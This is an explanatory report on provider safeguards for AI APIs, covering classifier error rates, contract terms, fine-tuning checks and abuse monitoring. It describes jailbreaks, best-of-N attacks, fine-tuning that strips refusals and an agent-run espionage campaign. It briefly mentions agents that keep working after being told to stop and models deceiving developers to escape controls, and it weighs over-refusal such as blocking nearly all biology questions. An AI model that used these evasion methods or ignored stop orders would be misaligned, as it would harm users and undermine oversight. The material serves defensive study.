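The clearest gain is the reduction in compute. The gain in accuracy is smaller. When Cunningham and colleagues reran the older design, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, close to their new system's 0.05%, although they contrast the new rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two before it.

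The security result is encouraging but is based on very few discovered vulnerabilities. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. At the first design's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced three or four serious vulnerabilities. Finding only one could be luck, since there was about a one in nine chance of that even if nothing had improved. Expert testers outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third system, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

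### Why most flags are wrong

Harmful requests are so rare that even an accurate classifier is usually wrong when it flags a request. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, 100 of them harmful. If its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and has a false positive rate of 0.1%, it will flag 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones each day.

- Correct flags: 95% of 100 = 95
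- Wrong flags: 0.1% of 9,999,900 = about 10,000
- Share of flags that are correct: 95 ÷ 10,095 = about 0.9%

If the provider moves the threshold, it gets either more wrong flags or more missed requests. The second row below shows the classifier just described, and the other rows use invented but plausible rates.

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | False positive rate | Wrong flags a day | Harmful requests missed | Flags that are correct |
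|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 99% | 1% | 100,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Low | 95% | 0.1% | 10,000 | 5 | 0.9% |
| High | 80% | 0.01% | 1,000 | 20 | 7% |
| Very high | 50% | 0.001% | 100 | 50 | 33% |

The best row depends on what happens after a flag. If reviewers spend two minutes on each flagged request, 10,000 wrong flags take 333 hours, a day's work for about 42 full-time reviewers. Blocking needs no reviewers, but each wrong flag leaves a customer without an answer. Handing the request to a weaker model is the least disruptive of the three, so the provider can set the threshold lower. Self-assessment has a 1% false positive rate and would flag 100,000 harmless items a day at this volume, so it also needs to mark which flags are urgent for reviewers.

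In a two-stage system, the second classifier screens only what the first stage passes on, so harmful requests can make up a larger share of what it sees. Cunningham and colleagues ran such a system alongside live traffic for a month, and the probe used as its first stage passed on about 5.5% of the traffic. For the imaginary service, that would be 550,000 requests a day. If they included all 100 harmful ones, one in 5,500 would be harmful, compared with one in 100,000 for a single classifier that screens everything. Most refused requests would still be harmless. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, the system would refuse 5,000 requests a day, of which at most 100, or 2%, could be harmful.

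A single flag is poor grounds for closing an account, because the flagged customer has probably done nothing wrong. A pattern of flags across an account is much better evidence of misuse.

### Fable 5 and the safety margin

Anthropic set a very low threshold for blocking requests to Fable 5. At launch it blocked almost all questions about biology, because its tests suggested that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they could not find elsewhere. Otherwise it would have had to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it improved the classifiers. Anthropic said that all the safeguards together triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. This is not directly comparable with the 0.05% reported by Cunningham and colleagues, who counted single requests, because one session can contain many requests. But Fable 5's users clearly met the safeguards far more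 often.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company narrowed the block that August. It classes questions as clearly harmful, dual-use (useful for both medicine and weapons), very likely harmless or clearly harmless. At launch, the classifier caught the first three groups and some of the fourth. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the very likely harmless questions that it still blocks.

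Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. People asking about symptoms or lab results should now rarely notice the filter. Unlike a classifier with only its threshold moved, a retrained classifier can make fewer wrong flags without missing more harmful requests, if it has become better at separating them from harmless ones. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement gives no miss rate. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the 85% drop came from better classification and how much from less cautious flagging.

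Cybersecurity went through a similar cycle. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after the US export controls, with a new classifier. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the classifier blocked the jailbreak technique that had prompted the controls in over 99% of cases. That is a strong result against one known technique, but it is little evidence of how well the classifier would block new ones.

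In its September system card for Fable 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic announced a wider margin because the new model was better at cyber tasks. Fable 5.1's safeguards still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but more flags than Opus 5's. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

Fable 5.2, released in November, keeps the same arrangement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two names refer to a single model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while vetted organisations can apply for Mythos. Mythos differs only in having looser safeguards, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The filters therefore make the model fit for general release, and a serious hole in them would give the public something close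 to Mythos.

### Fine-tuning services

Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model. The customer uploads a file of example requests and answers, the provider trains a private version of the model on them, and the customer uses it through the API. A law firm might do this to teach a model its house style.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, which makes safeguards outside the model more important. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways of governing AI models while people use them and concluded that fine-tuning removes the safeguards inside a model, but that controls the platform runs outside it can persist.

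This suggests a drawback of the Anthropic checks that use the least compute. A linear probe depends on the internal activations of the model it guards, and self-assessment depends on that model's judgement. Fine-tuning could change both, so a provider that relied on these checks would probably have to retest them for every fine-tuned version. A separate classifier works the same way whichever version wrote the answer.

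Providers can also check the training data before the job begins. When OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023, it ran customers' files through its moderation tool and a second checker based on GPT-4. Even a low false-positive rate can block many harmless files if the provider rejects any file with a single flag. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless examples, a harmless file of 1,000 examples has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of getting no flags, so the provider would reject about 63% of such files. It makes more sense to remove the flagged examples, or to reject a file only when the share of flagged examples is high.

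Some honest customers would still fail the screening. A company building a hate speech detector has to train it on hate speech, so a person may need to look at the file and ask what it is for. Training on harmless examples can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, so a clean file does not guarantee a safe model.

The provider should also **test the fine-tuned model** before the customer can use it. It can send the same harmful requests to the original and the fine-tuned version and compare how often each refuses. If the original refuses 980 out of 1,000 and the fine-tuned version only 900, the provider can withhold the fine-tuned version or add refusal examples and train it again. A fixed set of test requests covers only the dangers its designers thought of, so the provider should keep filtering live traffic after a model passes.

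Finally, the provider can **limit who may fine-tune**, and which models. It might require customers to be verified organisations, or exclude its strongest models from fine-tuning. In 2024 Anthropic offered fine-tuning for Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model in its range at the time, through Amazon's cloud. If fine-tuning removes a model's refusals, a small model can do less damage than a large one. Excluding the strongest models also restricts honest customers, who may want to adapt the best one available.

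### The objection from context

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that much of this effort is misdirected, because whether an output is harmful usually depends on how someone uses it, and the model lacks that information. For example, a phishing email tricks someone into opening a malicious link or attachment, but its text may only mention a deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. The harm is in the attachment, which the model never receives. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all, so they think the main defences should be tools such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

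They allow a few exceptions. Sexual material involving children is harmful however it is used, so a model should always refuse to produce it. They had also listed intimate images made without consent, but withdrew this example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person pictured consented. They added that many developers refuse all requests for nudes anyway, and that this trade-off is worthwhile.

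This concession weakens their conclusion. A provider does not need to know what a user intends if it refuses a type of request from everyone. Whether that is reasonable depends on how many honest users it would turn away and how bad the harm would be. Refusing all requests to write emails would be absurd, but refusing virology questions from the general public is much easier to justify, because few people need the answers and the worst outcome is a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be sure of not helping a bioterrorist, and Anthropic did roughly that when it launched Fable 5.

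Their argument about biology also relied on the dangerous information being readily available online. That was reasonable for the models of March 2024, but it does not suit Fable 5, which Anthropic found outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks. They were right, however, that the text of a request often does not reveal its purpose. Scientists have to grow a dangerous pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and Anthropic still sends professional questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model.

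The reply *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) argues that some safeguards belong in the model, and others in the system around it or the setting where people use it. The layers described here fit that view. Trained refusals and classifiers can deal with requests that are dangerous whoever makes them, but they are a poor defence against phishing, and better filters would not help, because a phisher's request can contain the same innocent text as a legitimate one.

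Other layers can supply some of the missing context. A customer that runs a hospital app knows its users are doctors and can set its own rules for them. Vetting a laboratory gives the provider similar knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor think misuse is far easier to find afterwards, when an analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account and sometimes at the attack itself. They count this as a possible safety advantage of closed models, although in 2024 they saw little public evidence of how well it worked.

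AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, have also weakened this objection since 2024. Zhang and colleagues describe an espionage campaign in late 2025 in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to break into roughly thirty organisations. The model carried out most of the operation on its own. When a model writes the email, builds the fake web page and breaks into the account, the conversation contains evidence of bad intent that a classifier can find. The objection remains strongest for small, ordinary tasks such as writing a single email, where the email scanner is still the better defence.

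## Contract terms for API customers

Every API customer accepts a contract with the provider, often by clicking a button or starting to use the service. The provider can use this contract to forbid phishing, including emails that a filter cannot detect because they read like ordinary office mail, and can close the account of anyone it catches.

OpenAI's contract includes a services agreement covering payment, suspension and liability, usage policies listing forbidden uses, and service terms adding rules for particular products. If these conflict, an order form agreed with the customer comes first and the usage policies come last, so a large customer that negotiates its own order form can get different rules. Under the May 2025 version of the services agreement, most later policy changes also don't apply to a customer with a signed order form until the form renews, so some large customers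 may not yet be subject to the usage policies of 20 November 2026. The current services agreement dates from January 2026 and, according to ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, keeps the earlier cap on damages, grounds for suspension and arbitration requirement.

### Forbidden uses and conditional uses

Many of the uses that OpenAI forbids are illegal or dangerous almost anywhere, such as fraud, child abuse material and weapons development. Other bans reflect the company's own choices, including those on real-money gambling, political campaigning and academic dishonesty. OpenAI permits some further uses on conditions:

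- Products that give people tailored advice requiring a licence, such as legal advice, need the appropriate involvement of a licensed professional.
- Automated high-stakes actions in areas such as education, housing, employment and credit need human review.
- National security, intelligence and police work needs OpenAI's approval, as do services that resell direct access to its models.

Anthropic has similar rules for high-risk uses. A qualified person must review the model's advice before it reaches someone who might rely on it, and the recipient must be told that AI was involved. If Claude controls dangerous machinery, someone must be able to stop the machinery at any time, and its safety limits must work independently of the model. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) are stricter about medicine, banning clinical use and medical advice. Google may also review apps that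 use weaker safety settings.

### Usage policies in 2024

In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) compared the policies of 30 developers. Nineteen of the developers were based in the United States, and 12 published the weights of their main model. Klyman read each policy line by line and gave every distinctly worded ban its own category, which produced 127 categories.

All 30 developers banned illegal content. The most common specific bans were on false or misleading information and on harassment, with 26 policies each, followed by privacy violations, discrimination and harm to children, with 21 each. Only nine policies restricted political content, eight restricted medical advice and seven restricted weapons. Anthropic's policy covered 69 categories, compared with 46 for OpenAI and six for the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. These counts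 measure wording more than strictness, because a ban on illegal content also covers material that a policy doesn't name, such as child abuse material.

Klyman also scored how similar two developers' policies were by the share of the 127 categories that both or neither listed as banned. Anthropic scored below 0.6 with each of six other developers whose models Amazon's cloud service offered, so each pair differed on more than 50 categories. The policies' different lengths explain only part of this gap. Anthropic listed 69 categories and Cohere 46, so the two could have scored as high as 0.82 if Anthropic's list had included all of Cohere's. A cloud company that sells all these models would have to enforce several different sets of rules, and Klyman found little evidence that such companies did so.

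Developers published much less about enforcement. Of 14 that supplied transparency reports, ten gave some general details, eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed whether they explained their decisions. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. Klyman suggests that some companies may publish policies mainly for public relations, since policies they don't enforce cost them nothing.

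Some of the rules in Klyman's comparison have since changed. Anthropic was one of the nine developers that restricted political content, but it now forbids deceptive election material but not ordinary campaigning. OpenAI still forbids campaigning and lobbying, but it dropped its explicit ban on military work in January 2024.

### End users and API keys

An end user is anyone who uses a customer's product. End users often have no contract with the model provider. xAI (2025), the developer of the Grok models, states this in its customer agreement. Providers therefore hold the customer responsible for what end users do. An OpenAI customer agrees not to let its end users break the usage policies and is responsible for all activity under its account. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* impose much the same responsibility and also require the customer to warn users that the model's factual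 statements may be wrong.

A sensible customer copies the relevant bans into its own terms, because otherwise it has made a promise about its users without clear grounds to remove those who violate the bans. Anthropic says its usage policy applies directly to end users, but a court might not hold them to a policy they never saw or accepted.

Customers are responsible for what others do with their stolen API keys. OpenAI forbids customers from buying, selling or transferring keys, and both companies require them to report unauthorised access promptly. If a developer leaves a key in the code of a phone app, anyone who extracts it can send requests at the developer's expense. The developer may also have to explain any scam messages generated through its account.

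### Training other models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers from using their services to build rival models. Google's rule covers any model that competes with the service. OpenAI's covers models intended as substitutes for its own. Since November 2026, it has explicitly barred customers from using the service to help build such a model by writing training tasks, scoring the model's answers or selecting training examples, even if someone else does the training. Anthropic's usage policy goes further and requires permission to train any AI model on Claude's outputs.

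These differences affect ordinary businesses as well as rival AI companies. OpenAI's services agreement lets a customer train a classifier on its models' outputs, as long as the customer does not distribute or sell the classifier. A company could train one on GPT's answers to sort its support emails, but would have to ask Anthropic before using Claude's.

In 2024, Klyman found that 22 of 30 developers prohibited either training on their models' outputs or building a competing service. These bans are hard to enforce because copying a model through its API can look like heavy ordinary use.

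### Suspension, termination and appeal

OpenAI may suspend a customer for any breach of its Services Agreement or policies, when the law requires it, or to prevent a "security emergency", which includes a credible risk of harm. It tries to give notice but can act without it where necessary. The previous contract, OpenAI's *Business Terms*, allowed suspension for policy breaches only if they were "repeated or material", and said that OpenAI would try to let the customer fix the problem first. The Services Agreement took effect on 31 May 2025, according to the forum thread *New OpenAI Services Agreement*.

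That change also made it harder for OpenAI to end a contract over a policy breach. OpenAI must now give written notice of a material breach and allow 30 days to fix it. This protection is limited, since a long suspension can damage a small business as much as termination.

Anthropic may suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that the customer or one of its users is breaking the rules, or if serving the customer would become illegal or materially more expensive. It accepts no liability for losses caused by a suspension. It can also end the contract without a reason on 30 days' notice.

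Customers who think OpenAI has made a mistake can appeal, but its usage policies set no deadline for an answer and do not provide for an independent reviewer. The next step is informal negotiation, which can last up to 60 days at OpenAI and 45 at Anthropic. The dispute then goes to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a court. A start-up whose only product has been offline for two months may go out of business before it reaches arbitration.

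### Indemnities and liability caps

OpenAI gives its API customers an indemnity, which is a promise to cover their costs if an outsider claims that its services infringe copyright or other intellectual property. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) extend the indemnity to the API's answers. This protection does not apply if the customer should have known that an answer was infringing, ignored OpenAI's filters, or modified the answer or combined it with products from elsewhere. Read literally, the last exception could cover almost any app, since an app combines the model's answers with the developer's own software. The indemnity also excludes beta features.

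Anthropic offers paying customers a similar indemnity with similar exceptions. Neither company promises to protect a customer against claims that an answer hurt someone, for example because it contained dangerous advice.

In return, customers indemnify the provider. Under OpenAI's agreement, this covers any third-party claim related to the customer's app, even if the customer broke no rules. Anthropic's version covers claims related to what the customer and its users submit, and to uses that break Anthropic's rules. It does not apply to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's breach or violation of the law.

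OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms each limit both sides' liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, and generally exclude lost profits. Neither cap applies to indemnities, and OpenAI's also does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A customer can therefore recover only limited compensation if the service fails, but may owe an unlimited amount if its app leads someone to sue the provider.

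### Example: a pupil misuses a tutoring app

A firm that sells schools a tutoring app for pupils aged 13 to 17 could not build it on the Gemini API, because Google's terms forbid apps that people under 18 are likely to use. Anthropic allows products for minors if they follow additional guidelines. OpenAI requires consent from a parent or guardian, which the firm could collect through the schools.

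One pupil gets the tutor to write dozens of threatening messages about a classmate and posts them online. The classmate's parents complain to the school, the firm and OpenAI.

| Party | Promises under the contracts | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Has promised the firm a working service and cover for some copyright claims; has promised the school and pupils nothing under this agreement | Ask the firm to suspend the pupil; suspend the firm |
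| The firm | Has promised OpenAI that its users will follow the usage policies; has promised the school whatever its own terms contain | Close the pupil's account; add a filter; appeal if OpenAI suspends it |
| The school | Has promised to follow the firm's terms | Discipline the pupil; complain to the firm or cancel the app |
| The pupil | May have accepted the firm's terms, though many countries let minors cancel such agreements | Ask the firm to restore the account |
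| The classmate and parents | Have made and received no promises | Report the pupil; sue under general law, but not under OpenAI's agreement |

OpenAI can ask the firm to suspend the pupil, and may act itself if the firm is slow. But the pupil's account is on the firm's servers, so OpenAI may have to turn off the firm's API key, which would cut off every other pupil too. This gives the firm a strong reason to act quickly. The firm can also do more than OpenAI because it knows which account sent the requests and which school the pupil attends.

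If the parents sue OpenAI, the firm has to cover OpenAI's legal costs and any damages, with no cap. It would probably have to do the same under Anthropic's narrower indemnity, because the pupil typed the requests and broke the usage policy. The firm could try to recover the money from the pupil or the school, but it is unlikely to recover much from a teenager.

The firm would be in a much weaker position if OpenAI suspended it by mistake just before exams. It could recover at most $36,000 in damages, the amount it had paid over the previous year, and could recover lost profits only if it proved gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

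If the pupil had instead asked for help with self-harm, that would also have broken OpenAI's policy. But the pupil would be the person in danger, and closing the account could make things worse. Klyman uses the example of self-harm to argue that usage policies often place responsibility on users who are in no position to bear it. Here, the firm and OpenAI are much better placed to prevent harm than the pupil is.

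### What a contract adds to a filter

Unlike a filter, which checks only the text of requests and answers, a contract also covers what people do with the answers. In the tutoring example, OpenAI can act on the parents' complaint even if none of its classifiers flagged the messages. It can demand action from the firm or close the account. It can also seek a court order against further abuse, since its arbitration clause makes an exception for this.

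Contracts work best on businesses with a reputation and money to lose. Klyman expects contracts to influence companies, whose lawyers worry about breaches, but not to change most individuals' behaviour. Companies also have staff who can pass the rules on to their users and watch for violations.

A contract is much weaker against a determined attacker. Someone who signs up under a false name with a stolen card has accepted the terms, but the provider does not know whom to sue. If it does identify the person, they may live in a country whose courts are slow or unwilling to enforce an American judgment, and they may have no assets worth pursuing. The provider can still close the account. It would have the technical ability to do so without a contract, but the contract also gives it the legal right.

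A contract also binds only the people who accept it. Someone who uses a stolen API key directly has no agreement with the provider, so the provider would have to rely on computer crime law or other legislation. Victims cannot enforce the contract either. OpenAI's services agreement denies rights to outsiders, so someone who is harassed cannot demand that OpenAI enforce its ban on harassment.

### Safety research and the proposed safe harbour

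OpenAI's usage policies forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing its safeguards. Anthropic forbids jailbreaking without prior authorisation, and Google forbids attempts to bypass its protective measures. Independent researchers often have to try to get past a safeguard to find out whether it works, so under these rules they risk losing their accounts, and with them the access they need for other research. The bans deter honest testers more than attackers, who are unlikely to care about breaking another rule.

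In 2024, Klyman reported that none of seven major developers gave researchers a comprehensive exemption from their usage policies. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies not to enforce these policies disproportionately against research. Klyman also suggested that some developers released research models without usage policies because restrictions could discourage safety testing.

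One proposed solution is a legal safe harbour, in which a provider promises not to take legal action against people who test its models in good faith and report their findings responsibly. Many software companies already make similar promises to people who look for security flaws. A promise not to sue would not stop a provider from closing a researcher's account, which is probably the more common worry, so an effective safe harbour would have to protect accounts as well.

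The main difficulty is that a researcher's jailbreak looks the same as an attacker's, and an attacker who gets caught can claim to have been doing research. Providers could ask researchers to register first, or let universities vouch for them. They could also require researchers to stop once they have demonstrated a flaw, without collecting a full set of dangerous instructions. Registration would exclude some capable outsiders, and the research would be less independent if the provider decided who could register. An outside body could make that decision, though the provider would have to trust it.

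None of the three companies' current usage rules contains a general safe harbour. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) does not list safety testing among the changes, so the ban on it probably predates that revision. OpenAI allows research, evaluation and benchmarking, which should cover ordinary performance tests. But its policies do not define where these end and "safety testing" begins, so a cautious researcher would have to ask OpenAI.

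The companies' rules allow testing they have invited or approved, such as the paid programme in which outsiders attacked Anthropic's classifiers. That programme produced valuable results, but Anthropic chose the target and decided what counted as success. Independent researchers may want to examine something the provider would not have chosen, such as whether its safeguards fail more often in less common languages.

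It is hard to measure how much research the bans prevent. The open letter shows that many people were concerned, but not how many had lost an account, and Klyman doesn't give a count either. Researchers who skip a test because of the rules rarely publish anything about it.

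## Monitoring use after access is granted

A provider can enforce its usage policy only if it detects violations. A check at sign-up cannot reveal violations that arise from later changes. Someone may steal the API key of a customer who passed every check. A shop may give its support chatbot a tool for sending email, so a trick that used to make the chatbot write rude text now makes it send spam. Attackers share new jailbreaks, and the provider may offer customers a stronger model than the one it approved them for.

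Some abuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries hundreds of slightly different wordings of one request until the model answers. If each wording has a 1% chance of success, 300 of them have a 95% chance of at least one success. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes a less obvious example, in which a user asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A system administrator might well ask both questions, so someone has to look at the account's other activity.

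Models, as well as users, can cause problems. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions agents that continue a task after the user tells them to stop, a problem that checking each request separately could miss.

### What providers keep

Providers need a record of past requests to find such patterns. OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs, which can include prompts, answers and classifier results, for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. Anthropic also deletes most API data within 30 days. But if a classifier flags a conversation as a policy violation, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven, according to *How long do you store my organization's data?*. After Anthropic deletes the text, it can no longer check whether the scores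 were right.

Many companies reach these models through a cloud provider instead. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to models from several developers through its Bedrock service, whose rules changed quickly in 2026. In April, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described an automated system that stored no prompts or answers and involved no human review. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that when Claude Fable 5 arrived in June, customers who wanted it had to let AWS send their prompts and answers to Anthropic for 30 days. AWS's *Data retention* now describes a compromise in which AWS stores the data and its own staff do any reviewing, without passing the content to Anthropic.

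| | OpenAI's API | Anthropic's API | Claude Fable models on Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | Kept for up to 30 days | Kept for up to 30 days; always 30 days for Fable and Mythos models, by default | Kept by AWS for up to 30 days |
| Human readers | Trained OpenAI reviewers | A small group of approved Anthropic reviewers, with a tamper-proof record of each access | AWS staff |
| Zero retention | By approval; OpenAI can withdraw it for particular models | By agreement; for Fable models, only a temporary option for eligible customers | Eligible customers only, until 31 December 2026 |
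| Repeated flags | Warning email, then loss of access to the model | Warning based on violations across the whole API account, then possible suspension | Email asking about the customer's use; possible suspension if the customer breaks the rules or does not reply |

The Bedrock compromise keeps a customer's data with a company the customer already trusts, but an attacker can split a project between Anthropic's API and Bedrock. Each company then has only some of the requests, and neither may notice the pattern.

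AWS treats OpenAI's closed models differently. Under the current version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it keeps only the traffic that a classifier flags. This is better for privacy, but AWS cannot later look for patterns among requests that seemed harmless at the time.

### Counting flags by account

A single flag is weak evidence, so providers count flags across an account. Suppose a classifier has a false positive rate of 0.1% and the provider investigates any account with five or more flags. A harmless account that makes 1,000 requests can expect one wrong flag. If the errors are independent, its chance of getting at least five is:

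1 − Σ (from k = 0 to 4) C(1000, k) × 0.001ᵏ × 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0036, or about 0.4%

Here C(1000, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 1,000 requests the classifier wrongly flags. An abusive account whose requests trigger the classifier 5% of the time would average 50 flags per 1,000 requests, so it is almost certain to cross the threshold.

Even if each harmless account has only a roughly 0.4% chance of crossing the threshold, about 3,600 out of a million would cross it. If the service also had 1,000 abusive accounts, about 22% of the accounts under investigation would be abusive. That is far better than for single requests, where less than 1% of flags were correct in the earlier example, but too low to justify banning every account that crosses the threshold.

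In practice, errors are not independent. A toxicology laboratory regularly asks about poisons, and a developer may send the same instructions with every request, including a phrase the classifier misreads. An agent that retries a blocked request can turn one mistake into five. Suppose that half of all wrong flags fall on 1% of the harmless accounts. The overall false positive rate is still 0.1%, but those 10,000 accounts would receive an average of 50 flags each, as many as the abuser.

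| Flags needed for an investigation | Harmless accounts investigated per million, independent errors | Harmless accounts investigated per million, clustered errors | Chance of catching an abuser who makes only 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 632,000 | 403,000 | 99% |
| 3 | 80,000 | 25,000 | 88% |
| 5 | 3,600 | 10,200 | 56% |
| 10 | Fewer than 1 | 10,000 | 3% |

Raising the threshold for investigation to ten flags would almost eliminate mistaken investigations if errors were independent, but it barely helps when errors are clustered, and it lets most small-scale abusers through. The provider has to find out what the 10,000 accounts have in common. It could count flagged conversations instead of individual flags, so that retries count once, or compare a laboratory with other laboratories. It should also adjust for the number of requests, because a customer that makes a million requests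 can expect 1,000 wrong flags.

Abusers can stay below any detection threshold by spreading their requests over many accounts, so providers also look for signs that accounts are linked, such as a shared payment card. Ansari found that 15 of the 20 governance methods he rated already had a commercial technical basis, but judged them ready only when the company running the model cooperates and the user has low to medium capability.

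### Telling end users apart

An API account may belong to an app with thousands of users. If one of them asks for help with a chemical weapon, the provider sees only that the request came from the app. OpenAI therefore lets developers tag each request with a safety identifier, a string that stands for one end user. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends creating this string by hashing the person's username or email address. A hash function always turns the same address into the same string, and nobody can directly work out the address from the string. But someone with a list of email addresses could hash each one and look for a match, so a random internal number would protect users better.

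Safety identifiers are optional, but OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* gives developers a good reason to use them. If a customer's traffic shows too much suspicious cyber activity and the customer has not sent identifiers, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the whole organisation. If it has, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after warnings and human review. With identifiers, the school tutoring firm described earlier could have one pupil lose access during exams instead of all of them.

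The system depends on the developer's cooperation. OpenAI asks developers to stop blocked users from opening a new account in the app, which is difficult for a free app that requires only an email address. A developer who wanted to hide abuse could also invent a new identifier for every request. OpenAI could still act against the developer's whole account, so identifiers mainly help honest developers with a few bad users.

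OpenAI also says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. A developer could presumably give a wrongly blocked person a new identifier, but a new identifier would also let a correctly blocked person evade the block.

### Investigation, warnings and bans

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes what happens after an exchange on ChatGPT is flagged. Trained reviewers look at the exchange, the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the flag, pass it on for closer review or decide that the user has broken the rules. For a serious violation, OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately, and may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

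Cloud companies may automate more of this monitoring. When Microsoft finds signs of abuse on the Azure service that hosts OpenAI's models, it may select a sample of the customer's prompts and answers. AI models usually review the sample first, and people look at it if necessary. This saves labour and exposes less customer data to staff, but a language model may repeat the original classifier's mistake if the same wording causes both to err.

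OpenAI escalates its response to API customers in steps. It can hold back an answer while it runs more checks, then send either the whole answer or nothing. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests to GPT-5, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it ends the organisation's access to the model. A week gives an honest developer time to find the user responsible, but it could also leave an attacker's agent running for days, so OpenAI also needs filters that stop individual requests.

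A warning helps only if the customer can tell what triggered it. OpenAI's system can send developers a notice that identifies the affected user, specifies whether it is a warning or a deactivation, and may include a reason. In the forum thread *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, one developer described getting a cyber abuse warning while building ordinary business software with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The reply to the developer's appeal did not identify the prompt or the rule involved. Without those details, a developer may trigger the same warning again. But OpenAI may have good reason to be vague, since a precise explanation would also show attackers what to avoid.

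Reviewers' decisions can also improve the filters. The provider can use confirmed abuse as examples of what to catch and cleared cases as examples of what to allow. If it uses only flagged conversations, the filters will keep missing the kinds of abuse they already miss. To find those, reviewers also need to check a random sample of unflagged traffic, follow up complaints from victims, and share findings with other companies.

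### Reports to authorities

US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such material, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new material.

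OpenAI notifies the police when ChatGPT conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It does not require the user to name a target, a weapon and a date, because someone planning violence may never mention all three. An API provider might know the user only by a hashed identifier, and would then need the developer to supply a name for the police.

Two state laws set deadlines for developers of the most advanced models to report safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026).

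These laws cover far less than a provider's usage policy. California's definition includes deaths or injuries caused by stolen weights or by loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. Most fraud, harassment and attempted cyberattacks would not qualify. California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors badly may miss incidents and never have to report them.

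### Cases from the threat reports

OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on some of the abuse they stop. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that the company banned.

The first group wrote in Chinese and asked for short English comments, written as if by Americans, complaining that data centres were raising electricity bills. A filter could not reasonably block such a comment, since many real Americans hold the same view. The deception became clear because the users also asked for code to automate logins on several social networks and uploaded a work report about creating accounts that would evade detection. OpenAI concluded that they probably worked for a private Chinese company serving provincial governments. It found no evidence that the campaign had spread much beyond its own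 accounts.

The second group produced comments and cartoons criticising American tariffs and technology policy. One user described the group's social media accounts as a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments. OpenAI also traced posts on X, where accounts sharing this material had contact with other accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT had leaked their data. Most of the posts got little or no response.

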